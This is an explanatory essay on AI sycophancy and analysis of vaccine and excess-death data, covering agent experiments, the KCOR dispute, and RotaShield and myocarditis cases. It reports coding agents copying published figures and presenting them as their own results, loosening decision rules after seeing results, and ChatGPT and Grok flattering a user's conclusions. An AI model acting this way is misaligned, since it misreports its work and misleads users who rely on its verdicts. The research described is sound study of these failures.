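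Newer models still accept false premises. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* gave models self-contradictory math problems, where the correct response was to point out the contradiction. GPT-5.2, on its high reasoning setting, was sycophantic on 36% of the problems.

### Asking an agent for a particular result

Asher and colleagues at Stanford reported a more direct test in February 2026. In 640 sessions, two coding agents analysed four studies that had found no significant effect. The agents refused when the researchers asked outright for a significant result. When the researchers described the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents carried it out and found significant results.

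A search for significance can pass for a report of uncertainty because both involve running several specifications, which is normally good practice. The search misleads readers when only the best estimate is reported. An assistant can agree to run it and still prevent this by putting every estimate in the same table as the one the user prefers.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent's estimates separately from the conclusion it draws from them. The paper tested two agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. Each tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using survey data that 73 teams of human researchers had already analysed. The agents designed the study, wrote the code and stated a conclusion, 20 times under each of three prompts.

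The first prompt was neutral. The second told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws. With the second prompt, both agents' average estimates moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the hypothesis. Supporting verdicts rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, changes that chance could easily produce. Among the human teams, those who opposed immigration averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams.

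The third prompt told the agent to try defensible alternatives and choose the results closest to the hypothesis:

| | Neutral prompt | Instruction to favour the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, runs that supported the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Claude Code, estimates significantly in its favour | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Codex, runs that supported the hypothesis | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Codex, estimates significantly in its favour | 23.4% | 24.7% |

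Claude Code's verdicts reversed while its estimates hardly changed. Someone who checked only the numbers would have concluded that the instruction had no effect.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule states in advance which results would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. Claude Code included such a rule in 11 of its 20 plans under the neutral prompt, but in only 8 of 20 under the instruction. Of the 12 runs without a rule under the instruction, at least 10 supported the hypothesis.

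The paper's counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule supported the hypothesis, and both supporting verdicts came from runs without one. Under the instruction, 18 runs supported it and only 12 had no rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have supported it too. Writing a rule down was evidently not enough to prevent a supporting verdict. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from 10 to 2, so the model may have ignored its rule in many runs. In three runs it openly loosened the standard. In one of these, it decided afterwards that 16 of 18 effects in the predicted direction amounted to support.

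The same thing could easily happen with excess deaths. For the invented country with five baselines, the P-scores were 11.5%, 7.4%, 5.2%, 2.1% and 1.8%. A user's claim that deaths were more than 5% above normal would pass if most baselines had to agree, but fail if all of them had to. An assistant that chooses the rule after seeing these figures can give whichever verdict the user prefers, so it should choose the rule first, quote it in the conclusion and have a fresh session apply it.

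Codex seems less affected by the instruction, but the evidence is less clear than Alizadeh and colleagues suggest. With the instruction, the share of its estimates that significantly contradicted the hypothesis fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. They take this drop as a sign that the instruction did not steer Codex's choices, but we would expect steering to reduce contrary results. The drop may also be due to chance.

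The experiment covers one dataset and two agents, and Claude Code did what the prompt asked. Its conclusion would mislead someone who later reads it without seeing the instruction. Readers of health claims are often in this position, because a user can post an assistant's verdict online without the request that produced it. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, predicts that nuance will disappear when results are shared this way. It also predicts that one question will matter more as agents make it easy to run many versions of an analysis: "What exactly do I conclude on the basis of this glorified robustness analysis?"

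### When the model can see the expected answer

A user can also influence a model just by including the number they expect. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether earlier versions of the same two agents could reproduce 221 results from 54 published papers, given the papers' data and code. Claude Code reproduced 93.4% of the results and Codex 62.1%.

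For ten of the 221 tasks, the necessary data or code was missing, and the correct answer was that nobody could reproduce the result. The researchers repeated the test with the published paper in the folder, and again with both the paper and an instruction to favour analyses that matched it. Each agent tried each task three times. These are the shares of attempts on the ten impossible tasks in which it recognised the problem:

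| | Data and code only | Paper added | Paper and instruction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 100% | 63% | 70% |
| Codex | 100% | 90% | 60% |

When the agents failed, they tended to copy figures from the paper and present them as their own results. Alizadeh and colleagues emphasise the harm done by the instruction, but for Claude Code they compare the last column with the first. Comparing the last column with the middle one is fairer, and it shows that the harm to Claude Code came from having the paper, while the instruction made no clear difference. The instruction did make a large difference to Codex. Each percentage is based on only 30 attempts, so the smaller gaps mean little.

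The instruction also raised Codex's accuracy across all 221 tasks from 62.1% to 74.1%, because Codex gave up on far fewer of them. Pressure to reach a goal can make an agent keep working through a software error, which is useful when an answer exists.

The same problem arises when a user uploads an incomplete death register and writes that the total should be 1,150. If the March file is missing, the assistant should report that it can't calculate the total. If it fills the gap with the user's figure, it will appear to have confirmed that figure independently.

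### Steve Kirsch's KCOR method

One public case shows how these pressures affect a model over months of conversation. Steve Kirsch, who made the claim about the leaked New Zealand records, has used ChatGPT and xAI's chatbot Grok to develop and defend the Kirsch Cumulative Outcomes Ratio (KCOR), a method for comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people. He applies it mainly to the Czech file that has one row per resident.

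Kirsch, in *KCOR v7.3*, the documentation for his program, describes the calculation. The details have changed between versions, but the main steps are:

1. Choose an enrolment date after most people have had a particular dose. Group people of similar age by the number of doses they have had by then, and keep them in that group whatever they do later.
2. For each week, divide the deaths in a group by the number of its members alive at the start, and convert the result to a hazard, −ln(1 − death rate). For small rates the two are nearly equal.
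3. Estimate the group's long-term trend in mortality and remove it, so that groups with rising and falling death rates become comparable. Kirsch calls this slope normalisation.
4. Add up the adjusted weekly hazards to get a running total, H.
5. Divide the vaccinated total by the unvaccinated total, then divide that by the same ratio about four weeks after enrolment, so that every comparison starts at 1.

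KCOR(t) = [H vaccinated(t) / H unvaccinated(t)] / [H vaccinated(t₀) / H unvaccinated(t₀)]

Here t₀ is the starting week. Kirsch interprets a value above 1 as net harm. He claims that the Czech records show significant net harm at every age, with boosters worse than the first doses.

Keeping people in the group they belonged to on one date avoids immortal time bias, and comparing people of similar age avoids Simpson's paradox. The first problem is step 5, which assumes that the first few weeks show how the two groups would normally compare.

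Suppose a booster does nothing, and unvaccinated people die at a steady 10 per 10,000 a week. Boosted people die at 6 per 10,000 a week for the first five weeks, because people close to death didn't get the booster, and at 8 per 10,000 after that. After 50 weeks, 390 per 10,000 boosted people and 500 per 10,000 unvaccinated people have died, a ratio of 0.78. The ratio for the first five weeks was 0.60, so KCOR is 0.78 / 0.60, or 1.30. The inert booster appears to have raised mortality by 30%, even though boosted people died at a lower rate than unvaccinated people in every week of the study.

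Slope normalisation would not correct this. For the most recent dose, the program estimates the trend only from the 17th week onward, when both death rates in the example are already flat. Kirsch leaves out the earlier weeks to avoid fitting "early vaccine-related mortality increases". That choice assumes that the vaccine causes an early rise, which is what the analysis is supposed to test.

Kirsch openly assumes that, after these adjustments, any lasting divergence between the groups reflects the vaccine rather than remaining differences between the people in them. In support, he again assumes, as in his New Zealand analysis, that the healthy vaccinee effect rarely lasts more than three weeks, and he says that most people's enrolment dates come later than that. The Qatar study contradicts the three-week limit. Kirsch also argues that the effect should matter only among the old, since few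 young people are close to death, but that he finds harm at all ages.

Kirsch's best argument is a test of whether dying people skipped the booster. If they did, they stayed in the two-dose group and raised its death rate. As they died, that group's curve should have fallen while the boosted group's rose. Kirsch reports that the two-dose curve stayed flat. This result counts in his favour, but how large a fall to expect depends on the sizes of the groups and on how slope normalisation treats them. The program uses all but the first two weeks to estimate the two-dose group's trend, so it may remove part of the fall he is looking for. Vencalek and colleagues, using the same Czech file, found that the two-dose group's death rate rose to that of the unvaccinated as its healthier members got boosters.

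Another of Kirsch's arguments is circular. He writes that KCOR's assumptions hold if the vaccines are as safe as officials claim, so anyone who believes they are safe must accept its results. But dying people would miss their vaccination appointments even if the vaccines were perfectly safe.

His documentation also undermines the main claim that KCOR can show whether the vaccine saved more people than it killed. He acknowledges that if a vaccine instantly raised everyone's mortality by 5%, it would appear perfectly safe under KCOR, because the extra deaths would be part of the starting ratio. He concludes that the method understates harm, but it would also miss a benefit that began before enrolment and stayed constant.

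### The dispute with Saar Wilf

The most detailed criticism came from Saar Wilf, who runs Rootclaim, a project that estimates the probability of disputed claims. According to *Practically-A-Book Review*, Wilf offers $100,000 bets on Rootclaim's conclusions and accepted a similar offer from Kirsch. The two disputed whether the vaccines had killed more people than they saved, and by November 2025 Kirsch was calling it a $3.3 million debate (Kirsch, 2025, *The $3.3M debate*).

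Kirsch's newsletter includes ChatGPT's summary of Wilf's objections. The program had subtracted people with one dose from the unvaccinated group twice. Correcting this changed the one-dose result from 1.116 to 0.890, from apparent harm to apparent benefit, and lowered the two-dose result from 1.278 to 1.200. Wilf also found that the confidence intervals were far too narrow. A simulation widened one of them about fourfold, from 1.254–1.302 to 1.170–1.370. Moving the starting point by a few weeks lowered the two-dose result from 1.24 to 1.11.

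Kirsch accepted the coding error and fixed it. ChatGPT answered the other two points on his behalf by saying that the results stayed above 1 throughout. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that KCOR produces random noise, but it doesn't address the healthy vaccinee effect, which would push every version of the result in the same direction.

Wilf's most easily tested objection was that, by his calculation, KCOR's figures imply about 500 extra deaths a week among elderly Czechs nationwide. ChatGPT dismissed this as "more rhetorical" than analytic. But the country had about 35,000 deaths from June to September 2021, or roughly 2,000 a week, so the vaccine would have had to add about a quarter to the usual number. An assistant could have checked that against the death register in a few minutes.

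### What the chatbots told each side

Kirsch's newsletter reproduces a long conversation about Wilf in which Kirsch asked ChatGPT for its opinion in three ways. He first asked it to confirm that if the judges were smart, Wilf had lost and could only hope to confuse them. ChatGPT agreed and added, "There is literally no confounder that fits this pattern across all ages."

He then asked ChatGPT for Wilf's objections and its assessment of each. It still sided with Kirsch overall, but this time it conceded that the coding error had biased a result, that Wilf was partly right about the intervals, and that he was "technically correct" to say that KCOR can't isolate deaths caused by the vaccine.

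Finally, Kirsch wrote that a new chart conclusively refuted Wilf's objections. ChatGPT called the chart "devastating to every single KCOR objection", including the one it had just called technically correct. It now claimed that the chart proved the effect was "biological, not methodological".

ChatGPT also treated opposite results as support. It cited a two-dose value of about 1.20 as evidence of harm, and a flat two-dose line at 1.0, apparently from a later enrolment date, as proof that the method worked. In the inert booster example, a flat line for an older dose would not be reassuring, because the bias affects people who have just had a new dose.

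ChatGPT made substantial concessions only in response to the open question, and even then the conversation was full of Kirsch's views. It called him Steve and referred to what they had "worked through together". ChatGPT might have answered differently in a new session with only the code and the data.

The following month Kirsch changed the method. In *KCOR v6 enables radical transparency into vaccine data* (2025), he wrote, "AI led me astray earlier in the KCOR design process." He had realised the day before that the AI was wrong, redesigned the algorithm and found that it worked on the first run. The new version assumed that frailty within each group follows a gamma distribution, a standard statistical curve. It used this to account for how a group's death rate changes as its frailest members die.

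Kirsch told ChatGPT that the new design was "awesome" and that he didn't think anyone could do better. ChatGPT called it "the cleanest possible resolution" of the problem, said critics couldn't easily attack it, and offered to help him phrase it in "reviewer-safe language". The redesign may have been an improvement, but it still attributed any remaining difference to the vaccine, and ChatGPT did not question that. Kirsch had just learned that an AI had misled him for months, yet he used another enthusiastic reply as evidence that he was now right.

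Grok gave opposite verdicts to Kirsch and to one of his critics. In August 2025 Integral World (2025) announced an essay credited to Frank Visser and Grok, presented as a critical examination of Kirsch's claims, including one that Moderna's vaccine carried a 30–50% higher mortality than Pfizer's. The essay called KCOR "simplistic" and said that it didn't adequately account for other illnesses, age or selection bias. The newsletter's heading was "Debunking Vaccine Alarmism", which suggests that the critic wasn't looking for an endorsement.

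Kirsch's documentation quotes Grok recommending KCOR as "a legitimate method for assessing vaccine harm/benefit in observational data". Grok made this recommendation after Kirsch had challenged its first, less favourable review. A later Grok review found "no glaring errors" in the mathematics but suggested further tests on the oldest groups.

The critic's version was right that selection bias is the central weakness of KCOR, but age is a poor objection because Kirsch calculates the results separately by year of birth. Kirsch's version may well be right that the formulas have no glaring errors, but correct algebra doesn't make the starting ratio a fair comparison. Grok was right to change its answer only if Kirsch's challenge dealt with the causal assumption.

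Sometimes the user's question assumed the conclusion. In May 2025, Kirsch (2025) asked a chatbot whether it was true that nobody would want to admit that an electrical engineer had found the right answer when the whole scientific community had got it wrong. The chatbot proposed to explore the implications of his method being the "correct answer". It began with the scientists' likely embarrassment, although nobody had established that they were wrong.

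Kirsch treats such replies as review. He wrote in November that nobody had found a flaw in KCOR, "Not Grok. Not ChatGPT." He has also proposed that a Claude model judge a debate. A model could be a useful judge if both sides agreed on the wording of the question, each submitted its own case, and someone ran the judgement many times with the order of the arguments reversed. If one side writes the prompt, its wording may influence the verdict more than the evidence does.

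The case shows that a chatbot can accept a serious objection and then declare it demolished one message later, when the user has only added a chart and expressed satisfaction with it. These conversations can't show how often chatbots flatter their users, because Kirsch and the critic each chose what to publish, and people rarely publish a reply that embarrasses them. The replies also come from models that their developers have since replaced.

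### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to turn the user's statement into a question before answering it. Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that this reduces sycophancy. Parikh notes that they also found sycophancy rises as the user goes from asking a question to stating a view to expressing a firm conviction.

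If a user writes that the new vaccine killed 150 people in their county, the assistant can first restate the task as finding out how many more deaths than expected the county had and what could explain them. The restatement should keep the user's data and reasons, since those are evidence, and leave out how sure the user feels. Someone like Kirsch can do this without technical help by asking what the objections are instead of asking the assistant to confirm that those objections have failed.

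The wording of a question can still push a model toward an answer. In Parikh's experiment, models agreed 48% of the time when asked whether one name was the better choice, 31% when the question included both names, and 71% when asked whether to go with the first. For a claim about deaths, the safest approach is to list several possible causes and ask for evidence on each.

Developers can also add a standing instruction against sycophancy, but its wording matters. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) tested two such instructions over several rounds of conversation. One told the model not to agree with a statement solely because the user had made it. The other told the model to be sceptical of information from the user and to rely on its own knowledge. The second is poor advice for this task because the user's file may record deaths that are not in the model's training data.

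*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) includes a better-suited instruction as a point of comparison. It tells the model to treat the user's claims as hypotheses, to point out missing evidence and other explanations, and not to change its answer "merely because the user pushes back". The word "merely" leaves the model free to change its answer when the user finds a real mistake, such as a calculation that subtracts the same people twice.

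Of the remedies, hiding the expected answer has the clearest numerical support. In the reproducibility study, both agents recognised every impossible task when they had only the data and code, and both did worse once they could read the published results. An assistant can do the same by giving a fresh session the user's file and the restated question, without the user's total, preferred cause or earlier conversation. Once that session has produced a number, or a report that it can't, the assistant can compare the result with the user's 1,150.

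## Unwarranted scepticism and warnings that proved right

Telling an assistant to be harsh looks like an easy cure for flattery, but it can cause the opposite failure, unwarranted scepticism.

Sometimes the assistant judges a claim by its topic or by who made it. Senator Johnson publicised faulty military figures, but he also reasonably asked how the Defense Department had handled people who were both infected and vaccinated. The Military Health System's *Report on Health Conditions* (2026) breaks down the rate of each condition by vaccination and infection history.

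An assistant can also obscure a result with caveats that apply to every observational study. "Correlation is not causation", for example, applies equally to the user's county and every other county. A useful caveat identifies a specific difference between the groups and the direction in which it shifts the result, with a rough size if possible.

A third mistake is to treat an inconclusive result as a disproof. A study too small to detect a harm will probably show no significant difference, and an assistant making this mistake tells the user that the harm doesn't exist.

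### What happens when a user asks for brutal criticism

In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model written summaries of invented results, each with one of four instructions. They asked it neutrally what the data showed, asked it to be completely honest, told it to be "as brutally critical as possible" and look only for weaknesses, or told it to make the strongest case that the findings were important. They never asked it to state anything false.

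The summaries described an experiment on prompting, in four versions:

- a real effect, in which the average score rose from 0.583 to 0.867
- a confounded result, in which an apparent difference disappeared after allowing for the length of the responses
- no effect, in a sample of 120 that was large enough to detect one
- no clear effect, in a sample of 24 that was too small to tell

The model answered each of the 16 combinations 30 times, giving 480 replies. An AI judge that knew the correct interpretation then decided whether the conclusion was wrong. These are the shares of replies with a wrong conclusion:

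| Data | Neutral | Honest | Seek significance | Brutally critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Confounded | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Too small to tell | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

When the brutally critical model misjudged the real effect, it called the difference suspect rather than denying that it existed. It cited the sample size, the similar effects across tasks and the use of the same model as a judge. Some of these points were fair. Suspiciously uniform effects can be a sign of made-up data, and these data were made up. But the model rejected the result when these points only justified checking it.

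The 100% is more surprising, because these replies were meant to find good news but reported bad news too confidently. Most declined to claim an effect and mentioned the small sample, but then called the result a clean or credible null. With only 24 observations, they couldn't tell whether there was no effect or the study had missed one.

Balani and Panda write that these two combinations account for nearly all the errors, but by their percentages, the combinations produced 59 of the 88 wrong conclusions. Another 21 came from brutal criticism of the small study.

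The perfect score on confounded data doesn't show that the model can find confounders itself, because the summary it was given already included the check for response length. Someone working with a death register has to think of the confounder before checking for it. Doubt was also the right answer in this test, so a model instructed to doubt everything would have been correct without identifying the confounder.

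Each row of the table is based on a single summary, and another summary might produce quite different percentages. The AI judge also made mistakes. In the two worst combinations, it labelled almost every reply with a wrong conclusion "tone only", which was meant for changes that left the conclusion correct. Even so, the neutral instruction did best, with one error in 120 replies. A user who wants a rigorous review is probably better off asking what the data show than asking for a brutal one.

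### RotaShield and bowel obstruction

The United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants, in August 1998. Earlier trials of several such vaccines had recorded five cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another, among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one case among 4,633 infants on placebo. The difference was not statistically significant, and a careful evaluation found no link, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. But the rate was 2.3 times as high among the vaccinated, with a rough 95% interval from 0.3 to 20, so the trials were too small to show whether these vaccines raised the risk.

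By 7 July 1999, VAERS had 15 reports of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compared them with a background rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year. At that rate, after about 1.5 million doses, 14 to 16 cases would occur by chance in the week following a dose, and VAERS had received 11 reports of such cases.

An assistant that stopped there would have dismissed a real side effect. The CDC pointed out that reporting is incomplete, so the true number might be much higher. Thirteen of the 15 cases followed the first dose, and 12 began within a week of a dose. Reporting habits could explain that timing, but the agency also looked at hospital records, which included unvaccinated infants.

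At Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, the rate of intussusception in the week after a dose of rotavirus vaccine was 5.7 times the rate among unvaccinated infants, after adjusting for age. The 95% interval was 0.7 to 50, and the rate for that week was based on one case. Minnesota found three cases in the week after a dose, which gave a similar rate. The CDC wrote that the data "suggest but do not establish" a causal link, but still recommended postponing vaccination until November. The rotavirus season was months away in most of the country, so waiting would do little harm.

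*Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) confirmed the link between the vaccine and the illness. The study, which covered 19 states, compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 healthy infants of the same age, born at the same hospitals. The odds of the illness were 21.7 times as high 3 to 14 days after a first dose (95% interval 9.6 to 48.9). Comparing the sick infants with themselves at other times gave a ratio of 29.4. The researchers estimated that a national programme would cause one case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated.

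A letter in *Intussusception and an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (Miller, Nakagomi and colleagues, 2001) called this misleading, because the data showed only that cases clustered in time. If the vaccine had brought forward illnesses that would have happened anyway, the total number of cases would not have risen. But 17.2% of the sick infants had received the vaccine, compared with 12.8% of the healthy ones, which suggests at least some of the cases were additional.

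Government advisers withdrew their recommendation of the rotavirus vaccine in October 1999. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* noted that the decision might not suit countries where rotavirus was more dangerous. The virus killed 20 to 40 children a year in the United States, but an estimated 600,000 worldwide. An assistant can therefore accept that a vaccine causes harm without concluding that every country should stop using it.

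### Myocarditis after mRNA vaccines

*Clinical Presentation and Outcomes of Myocarditis Post mRNA Vaccination* states that neither of the original mRNA vaccine trials reported any myocarditis, and that the first reports came from Israel in April 2021. The trials were too small to be good evidence against a link between the vaccines and myocarditis. About 22,000 people received Pfizer's vaccine in its trial. Even if all of them had been young men, the expected number of cases would have been less than one at the rate found in later American reports.

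By 11 June 2021, VAERS had 1,226 reports of myocarditis or pericarditis, inflammation of the tissue around the heart. Gargano, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients*, describe how CDC doctors reviewed 484 recent reports about people under 30. They had confirmed 323 by the time of publication, and in 92% of those the symptoms began within seven days of a dose. The reporting rates for the week after a second dose were:

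| Group | Reports per million second doses |
|---|---|
| Males aged 12–29 | 40.6 |
| Males aged 30 and over | 2.4 |
| Females aged 12–29 | 4.2 |
| Females aged 30 and over | 1.0 |

Young men get myocarditis more often than most people even without vaccination, so a high share of young men among the cases doesn't by itself show that the vaccine caused them. Health records in the Vaccine Safety Datalink gave stronger evidence, because the risk was higher in the seven days after a dose than 22 to 42 days after the second dose, particularly among younger males.

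Researchers in four Nordic countries then examined the records of 23.1 million residents. *SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and Myocarditis in a Nordic Cohort Study* reports 4 to 7 extra cases of myocarditis per 100,000 males aged 16 to 24 in the four weeks after a second Pfizer dose, and 9 to 28 after a second Moderna dose. A study of one large Israeli health organisation's records found 10.69 cases per 100,000 vaccinated males aged 16 to 29, according to *The benefit of vaccination against COVID-19 outweighs the potential risk of myocarditis*. A later American review confirmed 1,626 of 1,991 reports (82%), according to *The COVID-19 pandemic in children and young people during 2022–24*.

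In June 2021 the CDC's advisers accepted that the risk of myocarditis was real and still recommended the vaccines. They estimated that a million second doses in males aged 12 to 29 would prevent 560 hospitalisations and six deaths from COVID-19, and be followed by 39 to 47 cases of myocarditis. That estimate also needs checking, because it assumed 95% effectiveness for 120 days and counted only reported cases of myocarditis. Using the highest Nordic figure for Moderna would raise the myocarditis cases to 280 per million, which is much closer to the number of hospitalisations prevented but still half of it.

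### Deaths after Hurricane Maria

Official death counts can also be far too low. Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, and by December the government had counted 64 deaths. The count included only deaths that officials had attributed to the storm. If a man died weeks later because a power cut stopped his oxygen machine, his death certificate might mention only lung disease.

That month The New York Times compared the island's daily death records with those of earlier years and found 1,052 more deaths than usual in the 42 days after the storm. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore et al., 2018) surveyed 3,299 households and estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017, with a 95% interval from 793 to 8,498. In August 2018, researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths through February 2018 (2,658 to 3,290), and the government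 adopted their figure.

The new official toll was 46 times the old one. The university's researchers had to adjust for people leaving the island, because a smaller population has fewer expected deaths and ignoring emigration would have hidden part of the excess. The survey supported the critics' main point that the old official count was far too low. But its figure of 4,645 was a very rough estimate, and anyone who quoted it without its interval was treating it as a count.

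### What the confirmed warnings had that failed claims lacked

The two vaccine warnings concerned one diagnosis, within days of a dose, mostly in a particular group. They could be tested because investigators could look for the same pattern elsewhere and might not find it. In the damaged military database, by contrast, almost everything appeared to rise at once.

Investigators also moved to records that included people who had not fallen ill or had not been vaccinated. Kirsch's New Zealand file had no unvaccinated people, and Walach and colleagues used only reports. Puerto Rico's death records covered everyone who died, whatever cause the certificate gave. The estimated effects were also plausible in size. One extra bowel obstruction per several thousand infants is easily compatible with hospital statistics, whereas Kirsch's rate for New Zealand implied several times as many deaths as the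 country's entire rise in mortality.

None of the vaccine warnings had all of this at the start. In July 1999, the case against RotaShield consisted of fewer reports than chance would produce and a comparison with a p-value of 0.11. If a user's claim lacks confirmation, the assistant should call it unconfirmed and name the records that could confirm it. Because the vaccine cases are all examples of warnings that proved right, they can't show how often early warnings do.

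### Applying the same standard to benefits

The healthy vaccinee effect can hide a vaccine's harms and exaggerate its benefits. In June 2026, Cai, Xie and Al-Aly reported on 349,085 American veterans who had a COVID-19 booster and a flu vaccine on the same day, and 690,574 who had only the flu vaccine. Over eight months, according to U.S. Medicine's *Secondary Analysis Finds the Effect on All-Cause CV Events Especially Beneficial*, boosted veterans had 37.7% fewer heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events associated with COVID-19, or 2 fewer per 10,000 people. They also had about 24 fewer such events from all causes and 16 fewer deaths per 10,000.

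The next day, Prasad (2026) pointed out in *A new JAMA IM paper on covid shots contains a preposterous result* that the two groups' death rates diverge by day 10. He called this "impossibly fast" and concluded that the groups had differed from the outset and that this invalidated the entire paper.

The timing is a serious problem because immunity takes time to develop and people who catch the virus don't usually die at once, so a booster could prevent few deaths in ten days. Cai, Xie and Al-Aly do not appear to have replied publicly. In their paper, they attribute the larger fall in all-cause events to undiagnosed infections. For this to explain the whole difference, the booster would have to prevent about 11 cardiovascular events linked to undiagnosed infections for every one linked to a diagnosed infection. Even that wouldn't explain the early gap in deaths. They acknowledged that they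 couldn't rule out residual confounding, according to Medical Dialogues' *COVID-19 Vaccines Linked to Lower CV Risk*.

But Prasad did not give the size of the early gap, which determines how much of the benefit it could explain. Suppose the boosted veterans were already healthier, so that without the booster their event rate would have been 0.9 times the other group's. The ratio for COVID-19-associated events would then move from 0.623 to 0.623 / 0.9 = 0.69, and the apparent benefit would shrink from 38% to 31%. A larger difference in health could remove the apparent benefit altogether.

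Prasad also had to explain why the paper's negative controls showed no difference between the groups. He suspected they included too few events, though he didn't have the raw numbers. He preferred to use deaths from all causes as a control. That works for the first days after a dose, but not for later months, when the booster may be preventing some of those deaths.

An earlier study of veterans by the same group used the same comparison. Sensible Medicine's *Association of 2024-2025 COVID-19 Vaccine with COVID-19 Outcomes*, by a doctor who had written a book with Prasad, called this "kind of a brilliant design" because everyone had at least chosen a flu vaccine. The doctor wanted figures for total deaths and thought a fall in both these and COVID-19 deaths would be powerful evidence. When the new study reported fewer total deaths, Prasad treated the result as disqualifying. Both positions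 are defensible, because a gap in deaths that opens slowly means something different from one that opens in ten days. An assistant should decide which pattern would suggest a benefit and which would suggest bias before looking at the curves.

Prasad had earlier raised a similar objection to an Israeli study, and its researchers had partly conceded it. The study had found 90% lower COVID-19 mortality among people with a booster, after adjustment. In a letter, Høeg, Duriseti and Prasad calculated that the boosted group's unadjusted death rate from causes other than COVID-19 was 94.8% lower, almost the same as the unadjusted difference for COVID-19. Arbel, Sergienko and Netzer (2023) replied with adjusted figures in *Potential "Healthy Vaccinee Bias" in a Study of BNT162b2 Vaccine against Covid-19*. Boosted people had 0.23 times the death rate of unboosted people from other causes, and 0.10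 times the death rate from COVID-19. The researchers acknowledged a "strong, unexplained association" between the booster and fewer other deaths. As a rough correction, dividing 0.10 by 0.23 gives 0.43, or a 57% reduction in COVID-19 deaths. By this estimate, the critics were right that 90% was too high, but the booster still had a substantial benefit.

The same comparison of veterans has also been used as evidence of safety. *Adverse Events After Same-Day COVID-19 and Influenza Vaccination Versus Influenza Vaccination Alone* (Xie, Choi and Al-Aly, 2026) examined the 90 days after vaccination. According to CIDRAP's *Vaccine double-header*, the study covered 46 adverse reactions in about 705,000 people who had both vaccines and 1.8 million who had only the flu vaccine, and found no increased risk. If the flu-only group was sicker to begin with, that difference would hide harm from the COVID-19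 vaccine as well as exaggerate its benefit. An assistant that raises the healthy vaccinee effect against the benefit study should therefore also raise it against the safety study.

Both sides have been inconsistent about this. Kirsch endorsed Prasad's post and called the benefit "very clearly unadjusted selection bias", but the benefit built up over eight months, and his own KCOR method assumes that this bias rarely lasts more than three weeks. On the other side, CIDRAP's *Updated COVID vaccines cut risk of hospital care, heart complications* quotes the former FDA commissioner Robert Califf, who wrote that the veterans study and another booster study, combined with earlier data, were strong evidence that benefits outweigh risks "across the population". But the veterans study did not assess adverse events, and its main result was statistically significant only in people over 75.

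### How much prior evidence should count

An assistant shouldn't judge a user's analysis as if nobody had studied the question before. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a new result on an existing belief:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the result would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. Suppose earlier studies leave a 1% chance that a claim is true, which is odds of 1 to 99, and the user's result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 99, and the probability rises to 3 / 102, or about 3%, so the result is evidence for the claim, but the claim is still probably false.

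A tiny p-value doesn't guarantee a high likelihood ratio. If people who were already dying missed their vaccination appointments, a lower death rate among the vaccinated is nearly as likely with a useless vaccine as with a good one. The ratio is then close to 1, no matter how many records the file contains.

Weak results can also add up. At ordinary rates, about 0.14 cases of intussusception would have occurred at Kaiser in the week after a RotaShield dose, and there was one. In Minnesota the expected number was about 0.5, and there were three. If the vaccine multiplied the risk by six, the likelihood ratio for n observed cases and μ expected ones is

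likelihood ratio = 6ⁿ × e^(−5μ)

This gives ratios of about 3 for Kaiser and 16 for Minnesota. Multiplying them gives 48, which raises a 1% prior to 33% and a 10% prior to 84%. The calculation favours the claim, because six is close to what Kaiser had already found, but it shows why dismissing each small study as inconclusive would have been a mistake. The ratios can be multiplied only because the two sets of cases were separate, so results from two models run on the same death register couldn't be combined this way.

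If an assistant finds no error but still doubts the conclusion because of earlier research, it should say so, name the research and describe what result would change its assessment. Otherwise it may present ordinary features of the data as flaws, as the brutally critical model did, and the user would waste time fixing a method that was never the reason for the doubt.

Critics can object that relying on priors makes official mistakes harder to correct. In late 2017, an assistant that started from the government's count of 64 would have rated 1,052 deaths as implausible. Language models are especially prone to this error because their training text may repeat an official figure thousands of times without adding any evidence. Independent warnings also can't accumulate if each user's analysis raises the assistant's probability that the claim is true from 1% to 3%, but the assistant starts again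 at 1% with the next user.

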